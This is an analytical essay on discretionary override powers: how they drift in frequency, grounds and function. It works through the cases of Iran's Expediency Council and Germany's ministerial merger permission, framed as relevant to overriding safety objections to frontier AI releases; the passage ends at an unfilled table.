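# Discretionary overrides of AI release and deployment decisions, and how such powers change over time

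## Vetoes, overrides and what it means for an override to drift

When Germany's competition authority, the Federal Cartel Office, prohibits a merger, the companies can apply to the federal economics minister, who may permit it if its benefits to the economy as a whole outweigh the harm to competition, or if an overriding public interest justifies it. The minister need not find that the Cartel Office made a mistake, and the decision does not change merger law for other companies.

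Many legal systems give some officials the power to override a refusal or prohibition. In Iran, the Expediency Council can approve a bill that the Guardian Council, a body of clerics and jurists, has rejected. In the United States, a committee of senior officials can exempt a project from the Endangered Species Act, and in Australia, the immigration minister can grant a visa after a tribunal has refused it. Similarly, a company's safety staff or a government evaluator may object to the release of a *frontier model* (an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time), and somebody above them may have the authority to release it anyway. A common worry is that such powers grow and end up serving whoever is in charge. This is an empirical claim and may be false. Testing it requires fairly precise terms, because a power can grow in several ways, some of them harmless.

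### The parts of an override

A *veto* is a decision by an authorised body that stops an action unless someone with the power to do so sets the decision aside. Political scientists often use the word more loosely. McNollgast, in *The Political Economy of Law*, for instance, applies the term "veto gate" to any person or group able to block a policy or delay it significantly. (McNollgast is the joint pen name of Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast.)

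An *override* is a power to set aside another body's decision in a particular case without changing the underlying rule. The German minister has a *permitting override*, which allows an action that a reviewer has refused. A *stop order* blocks an action that the ordinary decision-maker has allowed, as when a government forbids a sale that the regulator had cleared.

The effect of an override depends heavily on what happens if the person who holds it does nothing. McNollgast calls the outcome when a legislature passes no new law the "reversionary policy", and argues that the bargaining power of whoever controls the agenda depends on how attractive that outcome is. Overrides also have a default. A timid or absent minister with a permitting override errs on the side of caution, because the refusal stands, whereas inaction by a minister with a stop order lets the project proceed. A *sunset*,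 meaning a date on which a power or a decision lapses unless someone renews it, changes the default again, because supporters of the override must win a fresh vote to keep it instead of only having to block its repeal.

The *holder* is the person or body that formally exercises the override. The *controller* is the person or office that appoints, removes or directs the holder. In the merger case, the minister is the holder and the controller is the chancellor, who proposes the appointment and dismissal of ministers. Sometimes one person is both. The distinction matters most for committees, because a required vote of seven members is a much weaker check on power if one person can dismiss all seven. In *The political economy of state reform*, the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle (1999) similarly criticized economic theories that assume a neutral enforcer, arguing that whoever enforces a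 bargain, whether a judge, a sheriff or a godfather, also has personal ambitions and objectives.

### Why legislators build an exit into a rule

The obvious reason for an override is that legislators who ban harmful mergers or protect rare species cannot foresee every case, so some refusals will follow from the wording of the law without serving its purpose. This problem gets worse over time. The abstract of a paper for Caltech's *Ulric B. and Evelyn L. Bray Seminar in Political Economy* begins with the observation that fixed statutes often have variable consequences over time, and in the model it describes, government adapts mainly by delegating. An override is a narrow form of delegation in which the legislature keeps the rule and hands over only the exceptional cases. This is easier than amending the law each time, and the rule stays the same for other applicants.

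Another argument for a formal override is that it can take pressure off the reviewing body. If the law gives politicians who badly want a project no formal way to get it, they will press the reviewer instead. McNollgast gives an example in discussing the roots of the Challenger disaster. As spending on the space shuttle rose, more contractors and advocates of human spaceflight gained a stake in it. Congress pushed NASA for an early first launch despite misgivings among the people responsible for the technology, and the programme declared the shuttle operational although its own managers regarded it as unsafe. In that account, political pressure changed what the technical body was prepared to declare. If an official had been able to say "launch anyway" and sign for it, the misgivings might at least have stayed on the record as a refusal.

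Some scholars of bureaucracy share this diagnosis. McNollgast attributes to Jerry Mashaw and other "New Progressives" the view that agencies fail partly because elected officials intervene invisibly, day by day, on behalf of unhappy supporters. These scholars would make political oversight rare and visible. A permitting override with published reasons fits that remedy fairly well on paper, and the German record can be used to test whether it relieves pressure in practice.

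Legislators may also create an override to avoid blame. Morris Fiorina, whom McNollgast quotes, thought that electoral incentives lead legislators to "let the agency take the blame and the Congressmen the credit". A strict ban with an override allows much the same thing, because legislators get credit for the ban while somebody else has to grant the unpopular exceptions. If this is why an override exists, its creators may not have thought very hard about how the holder would use it.

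Shepsle points out that discretion also has a drawback, since nobody believes a promise that the promiser is free to break. His example is the closed rule in a legislature, under which members give up the right to amend a committee's bill. In return, the majority gets a bill that the committee would otherwise have withheld. The same logic applies when a minister can overturn a reviewer's refusal of a merger. The companies have less reason to redesign the merger to satisfy the reviewer and more reason to spend the money on lobbying, even in years when the minister overrides nothing.

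### What an open standard leaves undecided

The German minister decides by an *open standard*, a legal test, such as "public interest", whose content comes mostly from the person applying it. Lawyers contrast standards with rules. A limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguishes the two by whether lawmakers set the law's content before people act or an adjudicator does so afterwards.

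The holder of an override always knows which companies or people will benefit from using it, because they are deciding on a specific application, whereas the author of a rule usually does not know who will benefit. Suppose a merger would save 2,000 jobs in one region and raise prices slightly across the country. The term "public interest" does not settle whether regional jobs count, how many years the companies must keep them, how to weigh them against prices, or who has to prove that no other buyer would have saved them. The holder settles these questions already knowing which companies are applying.

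Adding detail to the statute helps less than one might expect. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, distinguishes how precise a legal command is from when its content is set. A statute can list a dozen factors for the minister to consider and still leave their weights open until the decision is made.

Open wording is still a sensible choice for rare and varied cases. Rules take more work to write and standards take more work to apply, so on Kaplow's analysis the case for a rule gets stronger the more often the same situation comes up. Drafting detailed criteria would be wasteful for something that happens once in ten years, but it makes more sense if a holder decides hundreds of similar cases a year. An override that becomes routine therefore loses part of the original justification for its vagueness, even if every decision was a good one.

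### Four measures of drift

*Drift* is the growth of an override beyond its founding purpose. It can show up in four places:

- *Frequency*: how often the holder uses the power, preferably as a share of the refusals that the holder could have set aside.
- *Grounds*: the reasons that the holder accepts. A minister who once required a threat to national energy supply might later accept the survival of a local employer.
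- *Subjects*: the kinds of case or person that the power reaches.
- *Function*: the job that the power does in the wider system. An exceptional appeal can become an ordinary stage of every application, or a way of making policy that the legislature will not pass.

How often an override is used and the grounds for using it need not change together. A holder might use a power twice in thirty years, the second time for something its founders never contemplated. Growth in the grounds counts as drift whether it comes from practice or from an amendment, though an amendment at least shows that lawmakers chose it. Founding purposes are sometimes so broad that hardly any ground could fall outside them. If an override was created to serve "expediency", a stable set of grounds is weak evidence of restraint.

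Whether an override drifts is separate from whether its outcomes follow the controller's interests. An override could expand enormously in response to hardship cases in which the controller has no stake, or it could serve the controller from its first day and never drift.

Political scientists also use "drift" in other senses. *Bureaucratic drift* is the gap between what the legislators who passed a law wanted and what the agency implementing it does. *Coalitional drift* happens when a later political majority replaces the bargain an earlier one made. Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle argued in 1989 that protecting a law against one tends to expose it to the other, because an agency kept under tight control by its founders will also obey their successors. In *A Race for the Regs*, MacDonald and McGrath describe how the US Congress might limit both risks. When one party controls both Congress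 and the presidency, they expect lawmakers to require agencies to issue regulations quickly, presumably while friendly officials are still in charge. Overrides are open to both kinds of drift, since a holder can depart from the founders' intentions by following personal preferences or by faithfully obeying a controller the founders never had in mind.

Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, used *policy drift* in a different sense, for changes in what a policy does without significant changes in its structure, usually because society has changed. Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, stress the failure to update the policy. *Litigating Policy Drift* gives the example of a minimum wage set in fixed dollars, which loses value with inflation. Opponents of a policy can cause drift deliberately. A little-noticed clause in a 1974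 US law barred states from regulating health plans that employers financed directly. Companies rushed to set up such plans, and after that, according to Hacker, they only had to prevent Congress from revising the clause.

Hacker sorts policy change by how hard it is to redirect a policy from within and how hard it is to pass new law.

| | Hard to redirect from within | Easy to redirect from within |
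|---|---|---|
| **Hard to pass new law** | Drift: social programmes cover less as new risks appear | Conversion: employers reshape the workplace benefits that the state subsidises |
| **Easy to pass new law** | Layering: tax breaks for private retirement accounts grow up beside public programmes | Revision: the 1996 US welfare reform |

The growth of an override through practice is a form of "conversion", Hacker's term, taken from Kathleen Thelen, for redirecting existing institutions to new purposes. (Thelen and Wolfgang Streeck later collected much of this work in *Beyond Continuity*.) The grid predicts that conversion is easiest where the people carrying out a policy have wide discretion and the policy lacks clear aims, which closely describes an open standard. When a legislature is deadlocked, people who want a rule changed therefore have reason to go to the holder of the override. Organised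 support for the original policy makes conversion harder, so a founding purpose with strong defenders may survive even very loose wording.

### An illustrative model

A small model with invented numbers shows why counting overrides is not enough. Suppose reviewers block 100 projects a year. Each project would bring some public benefit, *b*, and the values of *b* are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each override does the holder some political harm, *c*, such as bad press, a lawsuit or a row with the reviewer. The holder overrides whenever *b* is greater than *c*, so the yearly number of overrides is 100 × (1 − *c*). When *c* is 0.95, there are 5 overrides a year.

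Now let the cost fall by 10% a year because earlier uses went unpunished.

| Falls in cost so far | Political cost | Overrides a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 14.5 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 23 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 31 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 38 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 44 |

The holder's motives haven't changed, but the average public benefit of the projects that pass has dropped from about 0.98 to 0.78. If the cost stays fixed instead, there are still 5 overrides in the sixth year. If the first use goes badly and the cost rises by a tenth, to 1.045, no project clears it and the holder stops using the power.

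In another variant, every project also brings the holder a private gain of 0.2, perhaps as donations or a grateful constituency. With the cost at its original 0.95, the holder now acts whenever *b* + 0.2 exceeds 0.95. Twenty-five projects pass, 20 of which would have failed on public benefit alone. This number is the same every year, so the holder's use of the power is self-serving but does not drift in frequency.

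A count of 25 has other possible causes. A holder with no private interest would permit the same 25 projects at a cost of 0.75, a level that the falling-cost variant passes between its second and third falls. An ageing rule can also produce this count. If the rule comes to block more valuable projects, with benefits between 0.2 and 1.2, then 25 of them have benefits above the original cost of 0.95, and the holder who permits them is doing exactly what the founders intended.

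If the holder stands to gain privately from only half of the 100 projects, on average 12.5 of those 50 pass, compared with 2.5 of the other 50. Five in six overrides therefore go to projects in which the holder has a stake.

Real cases can count for or against each variant. If overrides become more common because the deterrent to using them weakens, use should rise after overrides that nobody punished and fall after a court defeat or a resignation, and later projects should be weaker than earlier ones. A long period without overrides after an unpunished one would be evidence against this variant. If the deterrent is fixed, the share of refusals overridden should stay roughly constant, even when the government changes. A steady rise in that share, with no change in the kind of project refused, would refute this variant. If overrides serve private gain, applicants with ties to the holder or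 the controller should do better than others whose projects have similar public value, and the favoured group should change when the controller does. Equal success rates would be evidence against this variant. The estimate of public value should come from the reviewer or from later results, because the holder's own reasons are under suspicion.

It is harder to say what determines how politically damaging an override is. Shepsle offers one idea in a parable about an old farmer tempted to eat the goose that lays golden eggs. The farmer has no future to protect, but custom requires the help of his eldest son, who will refuse because he expects to inherit. Similarly, a minister about to leave office has little reason to preserve the reviewer's authority, but might be more careful if the decision needed the cooperation of younger officials who hope to run the ministry one day. There is little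 evidence for claims like this. *Agency Design and Political Control*, an article in the *Yale Law Journal*, reports that almost no empirical research links the design of US agencies to their political responsiveness, and attributes this more to a problem of research design than to lack of interest.

The model also leaves out the reviewer's ability to anticipate an override. McNollgast borrows the phrase "the law of anticipated reactions" from Weingast to describe how agencies adjust to sanctions before anyone applies them. A reviewer who expects to be overridden may likewise stop refusing. Overrides then become rarer while the holder's influence grows, so a year without overrides could mean that the holder showed restraint or that no reviewer dared to refuse. Telling these apart requires a record of refusals, and ideally of the objections that reviewers drafted and then dropped.

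## Iran's Expediency Council

Iran's constitution lets parliament pass laws but gives the Guardian Council a veto over all of them. Under Article 4, in the translation published by the Foundation for Iranian Studies, every law must be based on Islamic criteria, and the Guardian Council's religious jurists judge whether it is. The Supreme Leader, the cleric who heads the state, chooses six of the council's twelve members, all experts in Islamic law. Parliament elects the other six, who are lawyers, from a list nominated by the head of the judiciary, and the Leader also appoints the head of the judiciary. In the 1980s the Guardian Council repeatedly vetoed bills that the government badly wanted, and the Expediency Council grew out of efforts to get around these vetoes.

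### The deadlock of the 1980s

Many of the disputes concerned property and work. The news site IranWire recounts that when the Guardian Council rejected a labour law in 1981, the speaker of parliament asked Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, the first Supreme Leader, to approve it himself. Khomeini let it take effect "temporarily". In 1984 the government and parliament appealed to him again, this time over a law on urban land, and he warned the Guardian Council against appearing to interfere in everything. Its members came to feel he was weakening them, so he assured them they had only God to consider. The Guardian Council raised the same objections to bills on foreign trade and mining.

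According to *Crisis as an Institution*, a chapter from a book on Iranian drug policy, parliament had also bypassed the Guardian Council by passing some measures as "necessities" on a trial basis. It justified this by a principle rooted in the Koran, that an emergency can make forbidden acts permissible. This helped with some urgent projects during the war with Iraq, but many other bills remained stuck.

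In 1987 the president, the prime minister, the speaker, the head of the supreme court and Khomeini's son Ahmad wrote to Khomeini asking for a body that could settle disagreements between parliament and the Guardian Council. He reluctantly created the Expediency Council by decree on 6 February 1988. He thought experts had already scrutinised the bills enough, and added another stage only to be on the safe side. By IranWire's count the new body had 13 members. Six were the Guardian Council's religious jurists, so almost half the seats belonged to people whose decisions the Expediency Council could overrule. It could act only on bills that parliament had passed and the Guardian Council had rejected.

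That narrow remit is the usual baseline for measuring the Council's later growth, but it may be the wrong one. Asghar Schirazi, a historian of the constitution whom *Crisis as an Institution* cites, holds that an informal version of the Council had existed since 1981 and was already deciding the most important policy questions. If he is right, some of what looks like drift was the legal recognition of an existing practice.

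### The interest of the system

The Council decides by *maslahat-e nezam*, the interest or expediency (*maslahat*) of the system or political order (*nezam*). Khomeini had set out the reasoning for this a month before the decree, in a letter to Ali Khamenei, then president, after Khamenei gave a Friday sermon. He wrote that the state is the most important of God's ordinances and takes precedence over the other, derived ones. He also ranked government above prayer, fasting and the pilgrimage to Mecca. On this view, a government may set a religious rule aside when the interest of the system requires it.

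The Expediency Council can therefore accept that a bill violates a religious rule and pass it anyway, without finding that the Guardian Council misread Islamic law. It also does not have to declare an emergency, as parliament did with its "necessities", or limit the law to a trial period.

The standard does not specify whose interest counts. Khomeini's letter refers to the interest of the political order and the people together, as if the two never conflicted. If a law protected officials at the public's expense, the phrase would not settle whose interest comes first, and the people applying the standard are senior members of the political order. *Crisis as an Institution* points out another oddity, which is that the Islamic Republic had to let its leaders reason in secular terms to protect Islam from the secular world.

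Iran added the Council to its constitution in the July 1989 revision, shortly after Khomeini's death. The table follows the translation in the Office of the Supreme Leader's *Leadership in the Constitution of the Islamic Republic of Iran*.

| Article | The Council's role |
|---|---|
| 110 | The Leader consults it before making the state's "general policies", and works through it to solve problems that conventional methods cannot solve. |
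| 111 | If the Leader dies or leaves office, it chooses one of the three members of an interim leadership. Three-quarters of its members must agree before that leadership can declare war, call a referendum or change the general policies. |
| 112 | It settles disputes between parliament and the Guardian Council, and considers anything else that the Leader refers to it. |

Under Article 112, the Leader also appoints all the Council's members and confirms its rules. He therefore controls the override, and he has a large say in the veto through the six jurists he appoints to the Guardian Council. Khomeini had used personal letters to overrule jurists he had chosen himself, but once the Expediency Council was in place, a Leader could leave that to its members.

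### How a disputed bill becomes law

Suppose parliament passes a labour bill and the Guardian Council finds that a provision restricting dismissals is contrary to Islamic law. The Guardian Council informs parliament, which can amend the provision to resolve the objection. Under Article 112, the Expediency Council becomes involved only when parliament, "considering the system's interest", is unable to satisfy the Guardian Council.

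Accounts differ on what parliament must do next. Iran Data Portal's *The Expediency Council*, a short overview, says parliament refers a bill by a two-thirds majority. Neither Article 112 nor the Council's 1997 rules, which the same website publishes in English as *Internal Bylaw of the Expediency Council*, cont
ains this threshold. Under the bylaw, parliament votes to maintain its position, announces the result and sends the bill to the Council. Article 112 also requires an "order of the Leader", which could mean a separate order for each bill, but the bylaw includes no such step for these disputes. It also allows the president to request a review of a law, and the head of the Council to put a controversial bill on the agenda.

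The head of the Council forwards the labour bill to a commission of members. The commission can consult outside experts, and it reports back with the signatures of those for and against. In the full meeting, a member of the Guardian Council speaks first, followed by the chair of the relevant parliamentary commission and the responsible minister. Two members then argue for the proposal and two against, and the Council votes.

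A meeting needs two-thirds of the members, and the bylaw requires an absolute majority of those present for a decision. In a Council of 48, the quorum is 32, so 17 votes could overturn the veto. About two decades after the bylaw, IranWire reported that such decisions need two-thirds of the votes, which would be 22 in the same meeting. A later amendment might explain the difference.

The Expediency Council can go beyond choosing between the two sides and change other parts of the bill if its solution to the dismissals article requires it. It needs the Leader's approval to reopen a section that the Guardian Council never contested but on which the decision depends. The head of the Expediency Council then signs the text and sends it to parliament. *Crisis as an Institution* describes the Leader's endorsement as a further requirement that is a formality in practice, but the bylaw does not require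 it for this kind of dispute. According to the chapter, only the Expediency Council can amend the result afterwards, not parliament or the Guardian Council.

### Drug law and the power to legislate

The Council began writing its own laws within four months of Khomeini's decree. On 29 May 1988, it approved an Anti-Narcotics Law of forty articles. The first comprehensive draft came from the Council itself, with Khamenei presiding, rather than from a bill that the Guardian Council had blocked. *Crisis as an Institution* suggests that one reason for avoiding parliament was that an open debate on drugs could have led politicians to accuse one another of corruption and laxity.

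The law kept addiction a crime and retained the death penalty for people convicted a third time of major drug offences. The Council set the law to expire after two years. Six months later, the Council removed the expiry date and put a new agency, the Drug Control Headquarters, in charge of carrying out the law.

Because only the Council could amend what it had passed, each change in drug policy had to come back to it. Between 1988 and 2001 it intervened in drug law eight times. It met on the subject every two or three months at first, and later every two weeks. The chapter calls this "dead-end law making", since parliament could not respond to new problems and the Council tended to act only when they became bad enough. A long-serving official in the Council's bureaucracy told the chapter's author that a worsening problem could be an advantage, because a critical situation made innovative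 decisions possible.

Drug law is an extreme case, however. The Council has legislated on many other subjects, but parliament has remained the ordinary lawmaker. The 1989 revision also narrowed the Council's powers in one respect. In its first year and a half, the Council could pass laws on its own, whereas under Article 110 the Leader resolves exceptional problems through the Council.

### From breaking vetoes to imposing them

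Early in 1997 Khamenei, who had succeeded Khomeini as Leader in 1989, issued a decree enlarging the Council's duties. The Council's first bylaw, drafted in February 1988, had ten articles. The version it adopted in October 1997 had 35 and described the Council as the Leader's "supreme consultative council". Besides settling disputes, the Council would now help determine the general policies of the state, which are broad directives on subjects such as the family, the economy or lawmaking. According to Iran Data Portal's translation, a clause on the secretariat already gave its staff the job of supervising how officials carried out the policies the Leader had approved.

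Article 110 gives that supervision to the Leader but allows him to delegate some of his powers. In 2005 Khamenei delegated part of his supervisory power to the Council. That same year, Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, the Council's chairman and a former president, lost the presidential election to Mahmoud Ahmadinejad. The Council later began to exercise this power through a Supreme Supervisory Board of its own members, which votes on whether bills from parliament conflict with the general policies.

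In practice, the board sends its objections to the Guardian Council, which returns the bill to parliament. A bill can now fail because the board thinks it departs from a policy, even if it breaks no religious rule or specific article of the constitution. If parliament refuses to give way, the dispute goes to the Expediency Council, which helps to write the policies and whose board raised the objection.

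This is conversion in Hacker's sense, because a body that Khomeini created to let bills through after a veto acquired a way of stopping bills. It also kept its power to override vetoes. IranWire reports that Iranians call the Council the "second Guardian Council", and that while Mahmoud Hashemi Shahroudi, Rafsanjani's successor as chairman, was ill, the Council's secretary, Mohsen Rezaei, opposed a number of parliament's bills, saying they violated the general policies. Vague rules about the secretary's duties made this possible. If this is accurate, a single official was using the new veto for a time.

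A reasonable argument for such a check is that the constitution lets the Leader set general policies and supervise their execution, and these policies would have little effect if parliament could ignore them. But this argument rests on the Leader's authority to direct the legislature, whereas Khomeini created the Council in 1988 because elected politicians could not get their laws past the jurists.

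### The Palermo and terrorist-financing bills

The Council can also stop a bill by failing to decide. Two bills of the late 2010s would have committed Iran to the UN conventions against transnational organised crime (the Palermo Convention) and the financing of terrorism. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, wanted Iran to join both. Supporters hoped to reconnect Iranian banks to the global financial system. Opponents feared compliance would expose the country's finances to its enemies and cut off money for allied armed groups such as Hezbollah.

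The Guardian Council objected to the bills, which then went to the Expediency Council and stayed there for roughly six years. IranWire was already describing them as stalled around the start of 2019. The Guardian Council's refusal stood unless the Expediency Council overturned it, and the 1997 bylaw sets no deadline for a decision. IranWire blames the two-thirds vote, which would let a little over a third of those voting hold up a bill. If the bylaw's lower threshold still applied, another possible explanation is that the head of the Expediency Council decides when a commission's report comes before the members. Either way, opponents could keep Iran out of the conventions without winning a vote to reject them.

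Members may have delayed partly on the merits. The United States had reimposed its sanctions in 2018, and members could reasonably doubt that foreign banks would return no matter what Iran signed. But the delay led the FATF to put Iran back on its blacklist in 2020, and Radio Farda's *افاِیتیاف* (2026) describes extensive banking and financial restrictions as a result.

The bills moved forward after Khamenei agreed in January 2025 to have them reconsidered, Al-Araby Al-Jadeed's *"فاتف": تقدم محدود في ملف إيران مع إبقائها على القائمة السوداء* reports. The Council conditionally approved both conventions during 2025, and Iran attached ten reservations. In February 2026 the FATF judged the reservations too broad. Iran's own Financial Intelligence Centre acknowledged that the FATF had not accepted five of them. In a statement carried by Mehr News' *انتشار سومین بیانیه مرکز اطلاعات مالی در پاسخ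 به شایعات*, the centre also complained that disagreement inside Iran had made the FATF stricter, because foreign governments doubted that Iran would apply the conventions. The FATF kept Iran on the blacklist again that autumn, according to Rudaw's *Iran to remain on financial blacklist over terrorism financing concerns*.

### The Council since February 2026

American and Israeli strikes killed Khamenei on 28 February 2026. The next day, an interim leadership made up of the president, the chief justice and a jurist from the Guardian Council took over under Article 111 (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The Expediency Council, whose members owed their seats to the Leader, chose the jurist, Alireza Arafi, as its spokesman confirmed in CGTN's *Iran selects Alireza Arafi as interim leadership council member* (2026). The three acted in the Leader's place for about a week, until the Assembly of Experts,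 the elected body of clerics that appoints the Leader, named Khamenei's son Mojtaba to the post.

In July, parliament met for the first time in 137 days, according to Radio Farda's *برگزاری جلسه در مجلس شورای اسلامی، پس از ۱۳۷ روز*. It passed a rule allowing it to meet online or outside its building in an emergency. Even this change to its own procedure went before the supervisory board, which found no conflict with the general policies, according to IRIB News' *مجمع تشخیص مصوبه مجلس برای برگزاری جلسات در شرایط اضطرار را تایید*.

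The war had killed several members of the Council, including Ali Larijani and Ali Shamkhani, two of the most senior figures in Iranian security policy. Kayhan's *ایران به هیچ قیمتی از تنگه هرمز عقبنشینی نخواهد کرد* reports that the members elected replacements to the board at a full session in August.

The board soon began blocking legislation again. On 15 September it objected to one article of a bill on international crimes and to large parts of another on enforcing court-ordered debts, including the dowries that husbands owe their wives. According to Mehr News' *بررسی دو مصوبه مجلس در هیات عالی نظارت مجمع تشخیص نظام* (2026), it cited the general policies on lawmaking and, for the dowry bill, on the family. On 13 October it rejected an act interpreting provisions of earlier annual budgets. Mehr News' *بررسی استفساریه احکام بودجههای سنواتی در هیئت عالی نظارت مجمع* (2026) reports that the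 board held that parliament was presenting new law as interpretation and committing more money than was available.

Of these four measures, the board cleared one and objected to three in whole or in part. Four cases are too few to give a rate, and rejections are more newsworthy than approvals. The grounds for the objections are more informative than the count. Parliaments ordinarily debate for themselves whether an "interpretation" is really a new law or whether a budget promise is affordable, but in Iran a committee of the Leader's appointees can overrule parliament on both questions.

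### How far the Leader controls it

The Leader has almost complete formal control over the Council. He appoints members for renewable five-year terms, confirms the rules and approves the choice of secretary. Other state institutions cannot audit the Council without his consent. As prime minister, Mir-Hossein Mousavi signed the 1987 letter asking for such a body. He then served on the Council but lost his seat once he was at odds with the leadership.

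Even so, the members do more than carry out instructions. *Crisis as an Institution* describes the Council as where the main parts of the state confront one another. Proposals on drug policy pass through a legal commission under the head of the judiciary, where institutions can block them, and the Council usually hears experts known to disagree. It can accept a proposal, reject it or send it back for revision. In 2015 Hassan Rouhani, then president and a Council member, publicly criticised the Council for interfering in the country's sixth development plan, which he regarded as his government's business. Tabnak's *عکس* shows that those attending in August 2026 included Saeed Jalili, a hardline former nuclear negotiator, and Ahmadinejad, who as president had clashed with Khamenei.

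Much of this evidence comes from drug policy, where the Leader may have wanted a workable answer more than any particular one. His routine endorsement of the Council's decisions is also hard to interpret, because he may have deferred to the members or they may have avoided proposing anything he would refuse.

The two conventions are a better test, because a powerful faction opposed them and the economic stakes were high. The bills sat for years and moved after Khamenei agreed to reopen them, which suggests that he could decide which questions the Council was free to settle. But his agreement did not end the argument. The economist Masoud Barati, who opposed the conventions, complains in Kayhan's *پوچی ادعاهای وزارت اقتصاد درباره FATF برملا شد* that the government used promises about the blacklist to push the Council into approving them. His account is partisan, but his complaint would make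 little sense if everybody knew that the members simply voted as the Leader told them. Most plausibly, they bargain in earnest over whatever he leaves open.

The change of Leader could provide a cleaner test of whether the Council serves whoever controls it. If it does, its decisions should shift as Mojtaba Khamenei's preferences diverge from his father's. But members serve five-year terms, so many were presumably chosen by his father, and most of the general policies that the board enforces date from his father's time. The objections of September and October 2026 could therefore reflect either loyalty to the new Leader or habit.

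### The case for the Council

Defenders of the Expediency Council can point to the process it replaced. Before 1988, a government that wanted to pass a labour or land law over the Guardian Council's objections had to petition Khomeini, who answered case by case and sometimes tried to reassure both sides. Under the Expediency Council's procedure, the objectors speak first and the members then vote. *Crisis as an Institution* quotes Saeed Hajjarian, a reformist thinker who saw in Khomeini's reasoning an admission that religious thought has to adapt to the problems of its time.

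The Council began with a punitive drug law but later backed a nationwide policy of harm reduction, which aims to limit the damage from drug use instead of only punishing it. Medical researchers and charities brought the Council evidence from pilot programmes. One study estimated that the approach could save 400 billion tuman, eight times the budget of the Drug Control Headquarters. Politicians might have found this policy hard to defend in open parliamentary debate.

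How much credit the Expediency Council deserves depends on what would have happened without it. Khomeini was already getting blocked laws into force by letter, so the state could resolve individual deadlocks, but the process was slow and erratic and depended on an old man's attention. The Council made the process regular, and after Khomeini's death it spared his successor from having to match his religious authority each time. This doesn't help to justify the Council's supervisory board, because when the board objects to a bill that the Guardian Council would have accepted, it creates the deadlock itself.

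## Germany's ministerial permission for prohibited mergers

Germany's economics minister has been able to permit prohibited mergers since 1973, but still cannot use this power to block mergers that would otherwise be allowed. Iran's Expediency Council, by contrast, began as a way to get bills past a veto and later gained a way to stop them. The German ministry can also restrict foreign takeovers that threaten public order or security, but under a separate law with its own test and deadlines.

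Parliament created the override when it introduced merger control. The override is now in section 42 of the Act against Restraints of Competition, and Germans call it the *Ministererlaubnis*, or ministerial permission.

### What the minister decides

The Federal Cartel Office (Bundeskartellamt) must prohibit a merger that would significantly impede effective competition, for instance by creating a dominant company. It may not consider jobs, energy supply or foreign policy. The minister considers these afterwards and normally must accept the Cartel Office's findings on competition. According to the German government's account in the OECD's *Public Interest Considerations in Merger Control* (2016), the minister can depart from those findings only if new facts emerge or the analysis is implausible.

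Under section 42, the minister can permit a prohibited merger on two grounds: economy-wide advantages or an overriding public interest. The minister must also take account of the companies' competitiveness abroad, and cannot permit a merger that restricts competition so much that it endangers the market economy.

*Die Ministererlaubnis im Rahmen der kartellrechtlichen Fusionskontrolle* (2015), a briefing by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), explains that the minister has no discretion in the strict legal sense and must grant permission once the conditions are met. The minister does, however, have freedom in interpreting those conditions. Under the briefing's interpretation, a merger brings economy-wide advantages if it serves the official goals of economic policy, such as stable prices, high employment and steady growth. Most large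 companies could claim to serve at least one of these. The minister may also give the loss of competition less weight than the Cartel Office did.

The government told the OECD that the law allows permissions only "in exceptional cases". The German wording, *im Einzelfall*, means "in the individual case", and the Wissenschaftliche Dienste read it as a ban on permitting whole categories of merger at once. Lawyers agree that ministers should use the power sparingly, but the law doesn't require permissions to be rare. If they are rare, the procedure and political habit probably explain it more than the law's wording does.

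### From application to court

The companies have a month from the prohibition to apply to the ministry. They can appeal to the Düsseldorf Higher Regional Court at the same time, arguing that the Cartel Office got the competition analysis wrong.

The Monopolies Commission, an independent panel that advises the government on competition, then weighs the claimed public benefits against the harm and publishes its opinion. The federal states where the companies are based can comment. Competitors, suppliers, customers and employee representatives can ask to join the case, and more than 30 parties did so in E.ON/Ruhrgas. The ministry hears them in public. The minister personally makes the decision and publishes the reasons.

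The minister can attach conditions, such as the sale of a subsidiary, but cannot put the companies' conduct under continuous supervision. Lawmakers did not want merger control to become a way of running whole industries.

Challengers can appeal a permission to the Düsseldorf court. The judges may not review the minister's assessment of the overall economic situation, so the Wissenschaftliche Dienste conclude that the court cannot review what counts as an economy-wide advantage or an overriding public interest. Challengers therefore tend to look for procedural mistakes.

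By the time a minister decides, the Cartel Office has spent at least four months on the merger and published its objections. The Monopolies Commission has usually published its own as well. A minister who overrides the Cartel Office therefore has to do so when the public already knows the arguments against the merger.

### A rare power with a growing list of grounds

The Cartel Office had reviewed about 45,000 mergers and prohibited about 200 by June 2016, according to the government's OECD paper. Companies had applied for ministerial permission 22 times. Ministers granted nine applications and refused six, and companies withdrew the other seven. The parliamentary briefing's count of 21 completed procedures in May 2015 fits the total of 22, since the Edeka/Tengelmann case was still open.

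Companies asked for an override after roughly 11% of prohibitions and got one after fewer than 5%, but those that persisted until the minister decided won nine times out of 15. All seven withdrawals came after the Monopolies Commission, which has no veto, had advised against permission, so its advice ended more applications than ministers refused.

Miba/Zollern, which the minister permitted in August 2019, brought the totals to 23 applications and ten permissions. A legal briefing on that case, *German federal minister overrides the prohibition of a slide bearing business*, also counts ten permissions, and only four in more than 25 years. The total appears not to have changed since, and Budzinski and Stöhr (2023), in *Energieversorgungssicherheit als Gemeinwohl*, still described Miba/Zollern as the latest case. When the Cartel Office blocked the meat company Premium Food Group from buying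 more of a competitor's German assets in June 2025, the company said it would try to overturn the decision. By November it was offering to withdraw if another meat producer took its place, Best (2025) reported in *Premium Food Group to rip up Vion deal*.

The numbers are low partly because the Cartel Office prohibits few mergers that the minister could then permit. In 2024 it reviewed about 900 mergers and prohibited one, according to the law firm SZA's *Wichtige Entwicklungen im deutschen Kartellrecht im 2. Halbjahr 2024* (2025). Companies withdrew four others during in-depth reviews.

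The record counts against the idea that each unpunished override makes the next one easier. Six of the ten permissions date from the first 16 years. After a minister permitted Daimler-Benz to take over the aerospace company MBB in 1989, no minister granted another permission for 13 years.

The grounds have behaved differently. The table covers nine of the ten permissions.

| Merger | Year | Main grounds accepted |
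|---|---|---|
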